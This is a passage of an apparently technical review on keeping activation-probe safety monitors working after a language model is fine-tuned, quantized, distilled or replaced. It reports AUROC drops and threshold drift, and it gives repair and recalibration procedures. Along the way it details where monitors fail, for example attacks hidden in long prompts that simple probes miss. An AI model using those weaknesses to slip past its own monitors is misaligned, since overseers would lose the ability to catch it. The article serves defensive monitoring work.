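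With five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 usable combinations. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as big, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three groups) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
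| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to preserve the activations too. Fine-tuning spoiled almost exactly the same probes whether its adjustments were kept separate or merged into the model's weights, so the cause is the change in weights, not the way the model is served.

The differences between monitors were just as striking. These figures cover all twelve updates, including quantization.

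| Monitor | Median AUROC before update | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe request (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful request (WildGuardMix) | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, and that models encode it in directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the updates also trained the models to rewrite this kind of text. But safety training hardly affected the XSTest monitor, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the monitor for it.

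In most cases the signal was still present but had drifted. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 of the combinations, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

This makes it possible to repair the probe without labels. Duan fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones on unlabelled prompts, as in the transfers between families, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 combinations Duan chose for this test, 105 needed no repair and the map repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it regained half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but recovery was usually much better than it required. For personal information, the repaired probes reached 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As expected, random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes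 perform worse.

Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the distance between its two classes. Duan compared these predictions with those of a lookup table that predicts the average change in similar past cases.

| What was new to the predictor | Rank correlation, lookup table | Rank correlation, predictor |
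|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| The monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor's improvement for a new model fell short of the 0.05 minimum Duan had required. A company whose model wasn't in the study would have to rely on this result, which is the weakest. The predictor can help decide which monitors to check first, but it doesn't justify leaving any of them unchecked.

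### Why do the two studies differ?

Distillation on 800,000 examples is a larger update than a LoRA fine-tune, yet it harmed the monitor less, so the size of the update can't explain the harm.

The choice of monitor explains more. Duan's most stable monitor uses the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos's probes, and on those prompts the two studies nearly agree. Most of Duan's big drops come from the personal information and WildGuardMix monitors. But Shire and Kim tested 16 public model updates on WildGuardMix and a second dataset, Aegis, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so something besides the monitor must matter.

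The results may differ partly because the studies applied their probes to different tokens and layers. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt at six fixed layers, including layers where a probe may be fragile. In their main tests, the other two studies averaged over several tokens and picked the layer that had worked best on the old model. An average may be steadier than the activation at a single position just before the model's reply, which fine-tuning is likely to change. But Duan found even larger drops in probes that read the response, so the use of the last prompt token does not fully explain the difference.

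The two studies also started from different models. Tsatsos mostly started with base models and moved to models that distinguish safe from unsafe requests more clearly, which can raise a probe's AUROC. Duan started with chat models that already made the distinction well, so AUROC had little room to rise and more room to fall.

Finally, Tsatsos reports averages over kinds of prompt, which can hide a large decline on one kind, while Duan counts individual failures. None of Tsatsos's averages would count as a big drop. But when Tsatsos fixed the layer for the distilled Llama, the AUROC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy, while the average fell by only 0.019.

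### A stable AUROC with a moving threshold

These results all concern ranking. A monitor also needs its threshold to keep working on the successor, and often it doesn't. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of the benign but alarming prompts in OR-Bench. With the same threshold, they flagged 38–68% on the distilled successors, although AUROC had barely changed.

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1%, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score, harmful and benign alike, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average and flags 15% of benign prompts, even though the AUROC does not change.

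Shire and Kim found nearly the same thing in a real model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then kept it for the new one. In the most extreme case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose to 15.1%.

| Update | AUROC before | AUROC after | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after | False alarms, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917 | 0.911 | 40% | 79% | 17.4 |
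| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.916 | 0.916 | 42% | 57% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.981 | 0.981 | 77% | 84% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.979 | 0.975 | 74% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruct | 0.978 | 0.973 | 74% | 37% | 0.06 |

The last row shows the most dangerous kind of failure. The monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but its operators might have thought it had improved because false alarms had almost stopped. Across the 18 main comparisons, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. None of these monitors would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that researchers fine-tuned against a frozen probe. The scores for harmful examples fell below the fixed boundary,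 while the two classes stayed separable.

Operators can detect such shifts without labelled harmful prompts. They keep the benign prompts that originally set the threshold *T*, score them on the new model, and estimate the new false-alarm rate from the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores:

estimated rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

Shire and Kim compared this estimate with the old model's and raised an alert if it had doubled or halved. For the updates where they tested this check across many layers, it caught 92% of the damaging shifts and passed 90% of the rest, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaging shifts.

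The remedy, choosing a new threshold, is also simple. When Shire and Kim did this using 1,000 stored or fresh benign prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 4% of its target. But this works only if the prompts resemble the monitor's actual traffic. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and on the same model it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

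Realignment doesn't remove the need for recalibration. Duan reports that no repaired probe needed its scores recalibrated, but judged the repairs by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. Shire and Kim checked the false-alarm rate after realignment and found it wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes alignment.

### What descendants inherit

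Studies of other internal components also find that fine-tuned models keep much of what their ancestors had. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, trained a probe on each attention head to tell correct answers from made-up ones, given a text or image that contains the answer. They used each probe's accuracy as its head's truth score, then compared the scores of all heads in a language model with those in versions that other developers had trained to process images.

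Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 lineages, the correlations were 0.77–0.98. They were still 0.51–0.64 for Vicuna when the ancestor and its descendants answered questions from different datasets. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04–0.08. The average difference in a head's weights was also much smaller between Vicuna and its descendants (about 0.03) than between Vicuna and Mistral (1.01).

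The inherited scores were useful. Choi and colleagues amplified the heads with high scores in LLaVA-1.5, a descendant of Vicuna that describes images. The share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't there fell from 23.0% to 17.4% when they used Vicuna's scores, and to 21.6% when they used LLaVA's own. On yes-or-no questions about images, the gains were mostly a point or less.

Unrelated models may still share such heads despite the low correlation with Mistral. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 of one model to match head 5 of another. Choi and colleagues raised the correlation between Vicuna and Mistral from 0.10 to 0.31 by applying a Procrustes rotation to the probes' weights. The rotation still paired heads by position, which could hide a better match, but it was also fitted to Mistral's own probes, which could have raised the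 correlation artificially. The result is weak evidence of shared structure and falls far short of what a monitor would need.

Sparse autoencoders also usually carry over within a lineage. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced the activations of Mistral-7B's chat version with an autoencoder's reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. The same transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Tsatsos also cites later work by Galichin and colleagues, in which autoencoders from base models reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse and the shared features activated on different inputs. A monitor that relied on one of these features could therefore behave differently even when the overall reconstruction remained good.

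### What developers report

Published accounts of deployed probes cover changes in the input more than changes in the model. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. With this weighting, even a modest shift in scores on ordinary traffic after a model update would matter.

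Kramár and colleagues found that a probe can fail when only the input changes. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Better probe designs missed only a few per cent of the attacks in long prompts. The researchers also passed uncertain cases to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone and used the language model on less than a tenth of requests.

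*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar combination in a production-grade system built by Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The researchers measured how often the system refused requests during its first week on real traffic. A separate text classifier is useful when the model changes because it doesn't depend on the monitored model's coordinates.

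Neither account gives evidence that an old probe can work on a new model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a collaboration between the University of Washington and Anthropic, assumes that each new model needs a new probe and new labels.

### Successors trained anew

That assumption is safest when the developer trains the successor from random weights, because the two models then have no weights in common.

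Probes kept nearly all of their AUROC when moved from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. This suggests that the newer models inherited weights, or at least coordinates, from the older ones, so these updates may not be direct tests between generations. Equal activation width isn't enough for a probe to transfer, since Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also have the same width and unaligned probes moved between them performed at chance. Fresh training is very unlikely to have restored the old coordinates. Running the old probe unchanged therefore gives a strong hint about whether a successor inherited its coordinates, which can't be determined from its version number.

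Shire and Kim had to exclude the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the activations differ in width, so the old probe can't run on the new model. No published study appears to have tested a monitor on a successor known to have been trained from new random weights. The best available evidence comes from separately trained models of different sizes or families, where fitted maps often transfer simple monitors but fail unpredictably on others. In one encouraging result, Kim and colleagues' probes in a shared space classified nine kinds of text with 95.4% accuracy on OLMo without any recalibration, so even the scores can stay comparable between unrelated models on easy tasks. However, they had fitted an adapter for OLMo and chosen models that were already compatible.

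If the monitor has to be retrained, the work of Wu and Wei helps to estimate how many labels that will take. They trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels, using pairs of examples that differ in only a few words so that vocabulary alone gives little away. They define the error as 1 − AUROC. For a model with *N* billion parameters and a probe with *D* labels, it approximately follows

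*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−*α*),

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*).

The first line gives the lowest error the probe can reach on that model. The second adds the error that remains because labels are limited, starting from 0.5, which is guessing. For probes that detect false statements in Qwen2.5, using all layers and tokens, *A* is 0.15, *α* is 0.22 and *B* is 3,400. The formula then predicts these AUROCs:

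| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Larger models therefore need fewer labels for the same result. The laws fitted on a family's smaller models predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

But the constants changed considerably between generations. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5, *B* fell from 3,400 to 400, and the reduction in the lowest error with each doubling of model size rose from 14% to 24%. A team preparing for a new generation would have to fit the laws again on that generation's smallest models. The better probe also depends on the number of labels. For Qwen2.5-32B, a simple probe on the last token was better with fewer than about 9,000 labels, and the probe that uses all layers and tokens was better with more.

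### A procedure for reuse

These findings suggest ordering the steps from least to most effort. It is best to begin while the old model is still available, because realignment needs activations from both models on the same texts.

1. Measure the old probe on the new model. If the widths match, run the probe unchanged on the labelled prompts that validated it, and record AUROC, the share of harmful prompts caught and the false-alarm rate. Check each important kind of request separately, and include benign prompts that sound harmful. Labels for prompts remain valid, but a monitor that judges the model's own answers needs labels for the new model's answers.

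2. Keep the prompt format fixed, or test its effect on the old model. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes that scored 0.77–0.83 on a model's original activations scored 0.16–0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt, and padding of the same length also did damage. A new system prompt could be mistaken for a change in the model.

3. Reset the threshold on benign prompts that resemble current traffic, even if AUROC is unchanged. With a target of 1% and 1,000 prompts, only about ten determine the threshold, so several thousand are better. Then measure again how many harmful prompts the monitor catches, using prompts that played no part in setting the threshold.

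4. If the ranking has deteriorated, or the widths differ, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones on unlabelled text from the monitor's own domain. Anchored probes are an alternative, and they also reduced the loss of AUROC after updates to Qwen2.5. Either way, reset the threshold again and repeat the measurements.

5. If the monitor still misses too much, train a new probe on the new model. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, since a probe that does no better has little to offer. Until the new probe passes the same tests, a text-based classifier can cover the gap, at a higher running cost.
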